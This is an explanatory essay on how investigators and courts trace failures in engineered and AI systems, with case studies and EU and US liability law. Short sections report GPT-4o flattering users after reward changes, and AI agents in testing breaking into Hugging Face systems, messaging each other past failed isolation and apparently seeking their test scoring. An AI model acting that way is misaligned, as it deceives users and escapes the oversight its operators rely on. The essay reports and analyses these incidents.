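On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after engine ignition, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) works backwards from the explosion:

1. The rocket broke up because it had turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, which put too much force on its structure.
2. It turned because the main computer had swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
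3. The main computer did this because it read a diagnostic message from a navigation unit as flight data.
4. The navigation unit sent that message because a software error had shut it down. A backup unit with identical software had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason.
5. The error occurred when the software converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. The number was too large, and the code made no provision for that.

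The evidence for this chain of events was unusually good. Searchers recovered both navigation units from about 12 square kilometres of swamp and savanna, and the units' memory held a record of the error. The navigation software's code was consistent with that record, and when engineers ran the software in a simulation with the actual flight path, it failed in the same way. The Board considered the technical causes established beyond reasonable doubt.

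The faulty conversion belonged to a routine that aligns the navigation unit before launch and has no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers had let the routine run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature but kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so a number that had stayed small on Ariane 4 became too large to convert.

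People had made a decision at each of these points. The engineers had looked for conversions that might fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the navigation computer's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about one of the three. Nobody appears to have checked their reasoning against a flight path, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. The specification also required the unit to shut down after any error. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware failure, because a backup can take over, but it doesn't help with a software error if the backup runs the same software.

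The Board wrote that the conversion error "in itself did not cause the mission to fail", although people often blame the loss of Ariane 5 on one line of code. Engineers could have saved the rocket by protecting the conversion, switching off the routine at lift-off or letting the unit keep sending its best estimate. As with the four repairs to the small network, these repairs don't identify a single faulty part. But investigators could compare each part with its purpose, and could see that the routine had no purpose after lift-off.

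Traceability helped less than a reader of the standards might expect. The Board praised the project's documents as complete and traceable, but it found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected. Outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the assumption behind that decision because there was so much documentation. The unit's supplier had followed its specification, so an engineer who traced the shutdown back to its requirement would have found that the software met it. The Board recommended that teams give the documents that justify code as much attention as the code itself.

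Testing could still have exposed the error. The project had planned to simulate the whole flight with real navigation units, but in 1992 it decided to use software models of them instead. The Board accepted the technical arguments for this decision but thought it risky to assume that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. It recommended testing with as much real equipment as possible and including the rocket's flight path in the specifications and test requirements.

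### Qantas Flight 72

The investigation of Qantas Flight 72 took longer and ended with part of the cause unknown. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down. The aircraft's computers commanded the movement for less than two seconds, but it threw people against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again, but less severely.

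The aircraft had three units that supplied data such as airspeed and angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. One of them had begun to send spikes, which are brief, wildly wrong values. The designers had expected occasional bad values. Normally the flight-control computers averaged the angles from units 1 and 2. If either angle differed too much from those of the other two units, the computers ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and used a stored value instead. This method handled single spikes very well but failed when one unit sent several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers then reacted to a false angle.

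The ATSB traced this part of the accident to a specific limitation in the algorithm. When Airbus developed the software in the early 1990s, its safety assessment had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes, so the limitation remained. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the limitation had affected an aircraft's flight path, a rate within what the certification rules allow for a hazardous failure. A system can therefore meet its required failure rate and still contain a definite design fault.

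Investigators had more difficulty with the unit that produced the spikes. They traced many of the spikes to its processor module, which was attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another, so that an altitude, for example, could be sent out as an angle of attack. They concluded that the error occurred when the module packaged the data, and that the stages before and after this worked normally. But they couldn't determine which chip was responsible or exactly how the fault arose.

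The investigators also could not establish what triggered the fault. It had occurred in the same unit in 2006, and it occurred in a similar unit in December 2008. Counting the one under investigation, these were the only three known cases in 128 million hours of operation, about one every 43 million hours, so running a unit in a laboratory was unlikely to reproduce the fault. The investigators inferred that a few of the more than 8,000 units of this model in service probably had a slight hardware weakness, but they could not find out how many because the records of production batches were incomplete.

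The investigators then considered possible triggers one at a time and found that a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference were all unlikely. Signals from a naval radio station near the aircraft's route, which many people suspected, were far below the level the equipment could tolerate at that distance. The remaining candidate was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip. The investigators could neither confirm this nor rule it out, partly because they had no practical way to test the units at a suitable facility.

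Engineered design therefore doesn't guarantee a complete explanation of a failure. But investigators could narrow this one down to a particular module and a stage in its work, because people had given both defined functions. That is considerably more than engineers can usually do with a trained network.

Airbus and the unit's manufacturer were also able to prevent another accident without knowing what had triggered the fault. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and the manufacturer modified the unit's self-tests to detect the fault more reliably. Before those changes were ready, Airbus gave pilots a procedure for switching off a faulty unit. When the spikes returned on another Qantas aircraft in December 2008, the crew switched the unit off within 28 seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarding learned components in much the same way.

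The manufacturer had analysed the unit's possible failure modes during development but missed this one. The ATSB concluded that such analyses have a limited ability to find every failure mode in complex equipment. Khlaaf's doubts about looking for faults one part at a time therefore also apply to some engineered hardware.

More than 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, which the ATSB also counted as a contributing factor. This had nothing to do with either computer, but it met the bureau's definition because fewer people would have been hurt if those passengers had worn their belts.

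### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's recorded data to establish how its software had interpreted what it detected.

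| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
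| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The classifier was almost certainly learned, since developers normally train networks for this task, though the NTSB's analysis doesn't depend on this. People walking beside bicycles away from any crossing may well have been rare in the training data, but nobody has shown that this is why the classification kept changing.

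The changing label need not have been fatal, because the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. But each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A program needs at least two positions to calculate an object's speed and predict where it is going. If a person moves 0.7 metres sideways in half a second, for example, the program can calculate a speed of 1.4 metres per second and predict that she will be another 3.5 metres across the road 2.5 seconds later. Without her earlier positions, the software at first treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, it treated her as travelling along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle usually would.

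This rule and the way the software handled pedestrians were both design decisions. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a marked crosswalk only if it had continuously classified and tracked that person as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had reported people crossing in the middle of the block. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the danger.

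The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then withhold braking for one second, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't warn the operator when the pause began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed the car to brake as hard as those limits allowed only if that could prevent a collision, not merely to reduce its force, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It hit her at 39 miles per hour.

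An inspector reading the design before the crash could have found these rules and objected to them without knowing anything about the classifier's weights. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because the radars might have interfered with each other. When a British research centre recreated the crash with a standard Volvo of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

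Nevertheless, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, rarely checking the videos of its operators, and failing to guard against people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB attributed the company's failings to an inadequate safety culture, and listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as further factors.

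The NTSB put the distracted operator ahead of the software that couldn't recognise a pedestrian when it assigned the cause of the crash. It considered errors inevitable in a system still under development, so in its view Uber should have expected misclassifications and planned for them. The investigators therefore concentrated on why none of the safeguards worked. Unlike the classifier, the operator had clear instructions to watch the road, and she broke them.

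*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) instead cites the crash as a notable example of an accident caused by inadequate or misunderstood safety requirements. It gives the crash only one sentence, but the NTSB's findings offer some support for this view. The software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road except at a marked crossing, which suggests that Uber's requirements had neglected people who cross elsewhere. The two accounts are compatible, because either an attentive operator or a better requirement might have saved the woman's life.

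Uber was able to make its changes after the crash without finding out why the classifier had kept switching labels. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It gradually eliminated the one-second pause, let the car brake hard to lessen a collision, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also put two operators in each car, installed cameras that detect when a driver looks away, and created a separate safety department.

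### Waymo and school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. In October 2025, the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless taxis after a video from Atlanta showed one driving around a stopped bus. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year.

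Waymo said it had identified a software problem that contributed to these incidents. That December it recalled about 3,000 vehicles. The recall consisted of a software update, which Waymo had already sent out in November. The Austin district recorded further violations afterwards, and federal accident investigators opened their own inquiry in January 2026.

"Software" is a very broad category of cause. In a driverless car, it includes trained networks, hand-written rules and the code that connects them. A car might pass a school bus because a network failed to detect the flashing lights, or it might detect them and stop, then drive on because a rule allowed it to go too early. Fixing the first mistake would probably require new training data, while an engineer might fix the second by changing a line of code. The later violations suggest that Waymo had not found every cause or that its remedy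 was incomplete, but they don't show which. A low overall crash rate wouldn't reveal such a defect, since a car can pass many school buses illegally without hitting anyone.

### Bad information or a bad system

In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Santoro (2026) argues that public debate confuses failures of information with failures of the AI system that uses it. His main example is a US missile strike in February 2026 that killed 165 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. In a preliminary investigation, military investigators blamed an outdated targeting database that listed the school as a military facility. Santoro argues that a person using the same database would have made the same mistake.

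This suggests asking of other failures whether a competent person with the same information would have done better. In Tempe, such a person probably would have. The street was lit, nothing blocked the view, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would have had time to see the pedestrian and react. The information was good enough, so the failure lay in how the car and its operator used it.

The test is harder to apply to Santoro's medical example, a model that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). A 2021 study found that the model had missed about two thirds of the cases at a Michigan hospital system. Santoro blames the patient records, in which staff had entered important values late or in fields the model couldn't read. He may be right, but the number of missed cases doesn't show why the model missed them. Researchers could find out by completing the records for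 those patients and running the model again. If it still missed most of the cases, the fault would lie mainly in the model.

Santoro wants every investigation to examine both the information and the system before reaching a conclusion. This is sensible, although the two are hard to separate in a learned component, because training data are information that has become part of the system. He recognises that training data differ from the data a finished model receives. A mistake in a database entry affects the decisions that use that entry, and someone can correct it directly, but correcting a mistake in the training data does not change a network that has already learned from it.

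### A model that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged doubtful ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company attributed the behaviour to a combination of training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

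As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose training favours the answer with the higher total reward. The main signal gives an honest answer 10 points and a flattering one 8, while user ratings give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| 0.4 | 7.6 | 8.4 |

Two teams might each propose a change that adds 0.2 to the weight on user ratings. Either change alone would be harmless, but together they would make the flattering answer score highest. Withdrawing either one would prevent this, so each meets the ATSB's definition of a contributing factor, and neither team is more to blame than the other.

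OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't publish an experiment that retrained the model without each change in turn, which would have tested the explanation directly. Its account of the release process is more certain. Results from its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to release the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

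OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version of the model. It also promised to block releases over behavioural problems. Researchers have since repaired some small models by editing their weights, but OpenAI did not need to find a faulty part because it had kept a working copy of the whole model.

### Worse answers from the same weights

A few months later, Anthropic had what looked from outside like the same kind of problem. In August and early September 2025, users complained that its Claude models had become less reliable. Some suspected that the company was deliberately lowering quality to save money. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic denied this and blamed three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its models:

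- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16 per cent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.
- A faulty server configuration sometimes gave a high probability to words that had no place in the answer, such as Thai or Chinese characters in a reply to an English question.
- A change to the code that selects the next word exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the processors. As a result, the software sometimes discarded the most probable word.

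The compiler bug shows how a model can fail even though its weights are intact. Suppose the network gives "Paris" a probability of 90 per cent as the next word and "Lyon" 5 per cent. If the surrounding program drops "Paris" before choosing a word, the user gets a wrong answer even though the network calculated the right one. The underlying problem was that different parts of the program calculated with different precision, so they could produce different results for which word was most probable. This is closely related to the rounding problem that Thinking Machines found.

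Engineers traced each of these faults to something people had written or configured, and corrected it there. They fixed the routing, reversed the faulty configuration and replaced the word-selection method with a more exact one. Finding the bugs still took weeks because the symptoms differed between types of server, the company's usual evaluations didn't detect the problem, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

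A user who saw only the answers could not have distinguished Anthropic's problem from poor training. An investigator with a suspicious answer should therefore run the same request on a known good installation before looking for a cause inside the network. If the answer improves, the weights are probably not the cause.

### Agents that left their test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports in August. METR attributed the break-in mainly to the agents' apparent goal of finding out how the test would score them. The controls meant to isolate the agents from one another had also failed, and the agents had been exchanging messages.

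METR could use the messages and reasoning that the agents had written, which are much easier to read than weights. Explaining the agents' behavior by their aims helps predict when agents might do something similar, but it doesn't identify what in their training produced those aims. Written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of how a model reached a decision. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the incident.

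### The cases compared

| Case | Where investigators placed the cause | Main evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Errors in the specification and design of the navigation software, which reviews and tests missed | Flight data, memory of the recovered units, source code, simulation | Switch off the routine after lift-off, keep sending data after an error, test with the real flight path |
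| Qantas 72, 2008 | A limitation in the flight-control algorithm and a fault in one data unit, with an unknown trigger | Flight recorder, design records, tests of the unit | New algorithm, better self-tests, a procedure for pilots |
| Uber, 2018 | An inattentive operator and the company's safety culture | Logged classifications and predicted paths, video, phone records | Changes to tracking and braking, two operators, closer supervision |
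| Waymo, 2025–26 | The driving software | Videos and the school district's counts | Software update, after which violations continued |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Combined training changes and inadequate release tests | OpenAI's own evaluations and user feedback | Return to the previous version, stricter release checks |
| Claude, 2025 | Three bugs in the systems that run the models | Anthropic's own server and software records | Corrected routing, configuration and code |
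| Hugging Face, 2026 | The agents' aims and failed isolation | The agents' messages and written reasoning | A pause in some training |

None of these investigators blamed particular weights. The Ariane 5 and A330 systems had no weights, and in Anthropic's case the faults were outside the weights. In the other cases, investigators identified something larger than a weight, such as a training change, an aim or the software as a whole, or they pointed to the people and safeguards around the network. The remedies addressed the same kinds of causes.

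Investigators might still have been able to find a cause inside the networks. But the NTSB's task was to improve safety, and it could do that without explaining every error the car had made. An investigator who can prevent another crash by restoring an object's tracking history has little reason to spend months studying a classifier.

The seven cases became well known because someone published an explanation, and a company that never discovers why its model failed has less to publish. These cases therefore probably make failures look easier to explain than they usually are. Seven cases are also far too few to estimate how often the cause lies in training, in ordinary code or in management.

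OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own products, and Waymo supplied the diagnosis for the recall. A company usually has the best access to the evidence, but it also has an interest in which explanation the public accepts. Three bugs in server software are less embarrassing than a model that has become worse, and no outsider could check Anthropic's servers. This doesn't justify rejecting Anthropic's account, which is detailed and admits several mistakes, but independent investigators would have made it more convincing. They would still have needed the company's help, just as the NTSB relied on data from Uber and the ATSB needed the cooperation of Airbus and the maker of the faulty unit.

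Even an independent investigator is limited by the available records. In Tempe, a camera showed where the operator was looking, her phone records showed what she was watching, and company policy prohibited using a phone while driving. From these, investigators could establish that she had failed to do her job. The car's logs also recorded each label the classifier assigned, but no requirement specified what any of its weights should do, so investigators could not use the logs to establish that a particular weight had failed.

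## What the law requires when no part can be blamed

Investigators can stop once they know how to prevent another accident, but a court still has to decide who pays for the harm, even if nobody can say which part of a network went wrong. European law deals with this by requiring developers to keep records and by letting courts presume, in some circumstances, that a product was defective. American courts consider what an ordinary buyer would have expected, or whether the company could have chosen a safer design.

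### What developers must document

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to write technical documentation, and *Annex IV* of the Act lists what that documentation must contain. Cars have their own approval laws, so Annex IV wouldn't apply directly to the camera network, but the network shows which of the listed items the developers of a learned component can supply.

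| What Annex IV requires | What the camera network's developers could supply |
|---|---|
| How the software components feed into one another | A full description, as far as the network's inputs and outputs |
| Key design choices, with reasons and assumptions | The architecture and learning configuration, though often the only reason is that this version scored best |
| What the system is designed to optimise for | The loss function |
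| Where the training data came from, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned them | Good records, if the team kept them |
| Test procedures, accuracy measures and signed test reports | All of these |
| Foreseeable unintended outcomes | The mistakes that people have thought of or found in tests |
| "The relevance of the different parameters" | Depends on what "parameters" means |

The word "parameter" in the last item is ambiguous. Machine-learning engineers use it to mean a weight, but nobody could state the relevance of each of a million weights. The drafters more probably meant the factors that affect a system's output, such as the brightness of a picture. Developers could measure how much the distance estimates change as the picture gets darker.

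Nothing on the list requires developers to explain why a particular behaviour arises. The closest items cover measures that help users interpret a system's outputs. A company could therefore comply and still be unable to explain why its network estimated that a white van was 60 metres away.

The documents would still help an investigator. Developers must describe how each version relates to earlier ones and what they changed over the system's life, which is close to the version history that Aravantinos and Diehl recommended. But Annex IV requires only a general description of the training data, which might not reveal that the set had just twelve pictures of stationary vans.

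These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classifies by their use, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes it easier for injured people to get hold of records. It replaces rules from 1985 and counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software that developers supply outside any business.

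Liability under the directive is strict, so claimants don't have to show that anyone was careless. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claimant can therefore prove a defect without knowing how the product works. If the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, as with a collision alarm, courts must also take into account any failure to prevent it.

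Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Courts must keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the cost and effort are reasonable, a court may also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, because a company could otherwise answer with a file of a million weights that nobody could read.

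Courts must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If a court has established a defect, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

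Another presumption fits neural networks particularly well. It applies when, even after disclosure, a claimant has excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, for instance because the technology is so complex. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely, and the court must presume it. According to one of the directive's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, claimants need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make the proof harder.

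The presumption helps claimants more in some countries than in others. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so claimants there benefit greatly from having to show only that it is likely. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the presumption may change little there if "likely" means more likely than not.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence.

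### A claim over the white van

Suppose a carmaker sells a car with the camera network and the collision buzzer in Germany in 2027. The car approaches a stationary white van at 10 metres per second. The buzzer should sound when the van is 25 metres away, or 2.5 seconds from impact. But when the van is 20 metres away, the network estimates the distance as 60 metres. The software calculates a time to impact of 6 seconds instead of 2, so the buzzer stays silent. The crash injures a passenger, who sues the carmaker.

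1. The passenger presents a video in which the van is in plain view and the buzzer never sounds. The court finds the claim plausible and orders the carmaker to disclose the car's log and the network's test results.
2. The log contains the estimate of 60 metres. In the tests, the network badly misjudged 6 per cent of stationary vans at dusk but only 0.2 per cent of other vehicles.
3. The passenger argues that the silence was an obvious malfunction. If the court agrees, it presumes a defect. A crash is a typical result of a silent collision alarm, so it presumes the causal link as well.
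4. If the carmaker persuades the court that the malfunction wasn't obvious, perhaps because the manual warns that the buzzer can miss vehicles, the passenger has another route. An expert testifies that nobody can trace the wrong estimate to a part of the network. The court accepts that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, finds a defect likely from the results at dusk, and presumes it.

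The passenger never has to identify a faulty weight, neuron or photograph. If the carmaker had withheld the test results, the court would have presumed a defect for that reason alone.

A driver who took one second to react to the buzzer would have had 15 metres left, and a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second stops from that speed in about 7 metres. The carmaker could argue more convincingly that the buzzer would have made no difference if the log showed that the driver had already seen the van and braked.

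The carmaker might also argue that nobody could have discovered a fault hidden among a million weights. This argument looks weak, because the defect is the lack of safety, which an ordinary test with vans at dusk revealed. It would be stronger if the network had made a mistake that no reasonable test would have found.

### Which countries have acted

The new rules cover products that companies first put on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive originally said "after 9 December", but the old rules covered only products from before 9 December, so neither set would have applied to a product launched on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

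The directive binds governments, which had to pass national laws by 9 December 2026. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Spain was still at an early stage in late October, and predicts that the old and new rules will run side by side for about ten years. In a country without a new law, an injured person generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself.

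Germany's law goes further on disclosure than the directive does. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that courts can also order third parties, such as suppliers, to disclose evidence. This could matter a great deal if a carmaker bought its network from another company, because the supplier would probably hold the training records. But the supplier may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and the court won't presume a defect if the supplier withholds evidence. The law therefore gives claimants less help in getting the records they would most need to trace a failure to the training data.

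A German court can also make the defendant compile or sort information it already has. It probably couldn't make the defendant retrain the network without certain photographs, since retraining produces new information.

The United Kingdom is considering similar rules. The Law Commission's consultation on treating software and AI systems as products runs until 14 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

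### Benavides v. Tesla

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and courts distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects. In many states, a plaintiff alleging a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. Florida also accepts a consumer-expectation test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use.

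*Benavides v. Tesla* applied Florida's rules to a driver-assistance system. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman beside a road in Key Largo while the driver was reaching for his phone. In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) decided which claims could go to a jury.

The judge rejected the claim of a manufacturing defect. The plaintiffs had no evidence that this car differed from its intended design, but they argued that mistakes in developing AI might count as manufacturing defects, since experts hadn't settled how to classify them. The judge held that a manufacturing defect arises when something goes wrong in making a particular item, not throughout a product line. A bad result of training fits the law's idea of a design defect better, because every car with the same version of a network has the same weights, so it affects the whole line.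 Someone could still argue that training is a kind of manufacturing, because it produces weights that nobody chose.

The plaintiffs' experts criticised three features of the design:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on roads outside its operational design domain.
- The car did too little to make sure that drivers were paying attention. It had locked this driver out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts, but he could switch the system back on after briefly putting the car in park.
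- The car's records showed that it had detected obstacles ahead, yet it neither warned the driver nor braked in time.

On the third point, neither expert could fully explain what had happened inside the system. One thought the lighting, visual noise and the angle of the parked vehicle were likely reasons. The other couldn't tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed on its own. The plaintiffs called the relationship between the systems opaque. The judge still sent the design claims to the jury, because there was evidence that a defect had probably been a substantial cause of the woman's death and her boyfriend's injuries. The law allows for several causes, and the plaintiffs didn't have to propose an alternative design.

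The judge was less lenient about unexplained opinions. The judge excluded one expert's view that Autopilot was dangerous because Tesla had released it as "beta" software, since the expert never explained how this increased the risk. By the same reasoning, a claimant would need to do more than point out that a component is a neural network that nobody understands.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The judge upheld the $243 million award in February 2026, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). About $200 million of it was punitive damages, as the law firm WSHB notes in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The remaining $43 million was Tesla's one-third share of the compensation.

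In a European court, a bystander could claim the whole sum from the carmaker, in this case about $130 million, because under the EU's directive a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce what a company owes for a defective product. An injured driver with the same share of fault would have received nothing in most American states, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), and the directive also allows courts to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault.

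In November 2026, Tesla was asking a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, rather than any defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* supports Tesla.

Claimants can also lose when everyone knows which part broke. The same court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, upheld a decision against a driver who was severely burned when his truck's fuel tank broke open in a crash. Under Georgia law, the tank's failure didn't make the manufacturer's design negligent.

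### An alternative design for a trained network

In a state that requires an alternative design, someone injured because of the camera network would have to propose one. Roughly, the options are different training data, a different objective or an added safeguard, and each needs different evidence.

A claimant who proposes different data, such as 500 more pictures of stationary vans, must show that this data would probably have prevented the crash. An expert with access to the company's training data could retrain the network ten times with the extra pictures, using a different random seed each time, and run the recorded images of the van through each version. If nine of the ten gave the right distance, the claimant would have a good case. If only four did, the extra pictures would probably not have prevented the crash.

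A different loss function might penalise overestimates of distance more heavily. The network would then miss fewer vans but make more needless emergency stops. Suppose that, per million stationary vehicles, the change prevented 30 missed vans and caused 400 needless stops. If one in ten missed vans and one in 200 needless stops led to an injury, the change would prevent three injuries and cause two. Jurors could reasonably disagree about whether that makes the original design unsafe.

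A safeguard is much easier to argue for. An expert can explain, without retraining anything, how a radar check would have overridden the wrong estimate, or how a limit on where the system operates would have kept it switched off. Two of the three criticisms in *Benavides* were of this kind. They concerned Tesla's decisions about where and how drivers could use the system, which the experts could judge without knowing why its software had behaved as it did.

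If claimants win mostly by pointing to missing safeguards, companies will have a strong reason to add them. This would come close to following Bloomfield and Rushby's recommendation to rely on the learned component as little as possible. But companies might have less legal reason to improve the training itself, because a missing precaution there is harder to prove.

### The responsibility gap

The law can make a company pay for harm without showing that anyone deserves blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody deserves blame for what some machines do. On his account, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine can usually predict its behaviour, but neither can if the machine learns, so it would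 be unfair to hold either responsible. Matthias concluded that society has to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

Matthias's premise about prediction is similar to Khlaaf's claim that a model's design doesn't determine what the model will learn. Matthias's conclusion is harder to accept, because a company that can't predict a particular mistake can still know that its network will make some mistakes.

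Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, defend a position in between. They define a strange error as one that people would find radically wrong, and that results from a change in the input that people wouldn't notice or would consider irrelevant. Their example is a medical system that diagnoses a brain tumour as meningitis because of an obscure pattern in the data. People are normally to blame for harm only if they were aware that it was likely or neglected to find out. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that this ground for blame is missing because nobody could have found out what a strange error would look like.

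They still allow that someone can be to blame. Many errors aren't strange, and developers who fail to look for them are partly responsible for the results. The mistake about the white van is one of these errors if tests at dusk would have exposed it. Developers and hospitals can also know that strange errors happen, allow for them in risk assessments, and tell patients about them.

This reply places duties on the people who choose to deploy a system whose failures they can't trace. They decide where it will operate, what safeguards it will have, what users will be told about its limits and when to withdraw it. The NTSB reasoned similarly about the crash in Tempe. It expected the software to make errors and faulted Uber for failing to plan for them. But the reply doesn't establish how much care is enough, and a company might take every reasonable precaution and still injure someone.

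For such cases, Rathkopf and Heinrichs recommend looking for ways to compensate victims that don't depend on finding a culpable person. Strict liability does much of this, but the claimant still has to prove a defect. If a car is as safe as people are entitled to expect, someone injured by one of its very rare mistakes may get nothing. The European Union's directive allows but doesn't require governments to set up compensation schemes for people who can't recover damages from anyone. Money may not satisfy every victim, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept that there may be a "retribution gap", in which victims want someone punished but nobody deserves it.

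*Mind the gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020) connects three problems. The engineering problem is a semantic gap between what people intend and what they specify. The moral problem is a responsibility gap, which exists when the normal conditions for blaming someone are missing. The legal problem is a liability gap, which exists when the normal conditions for compensating victims are missing.

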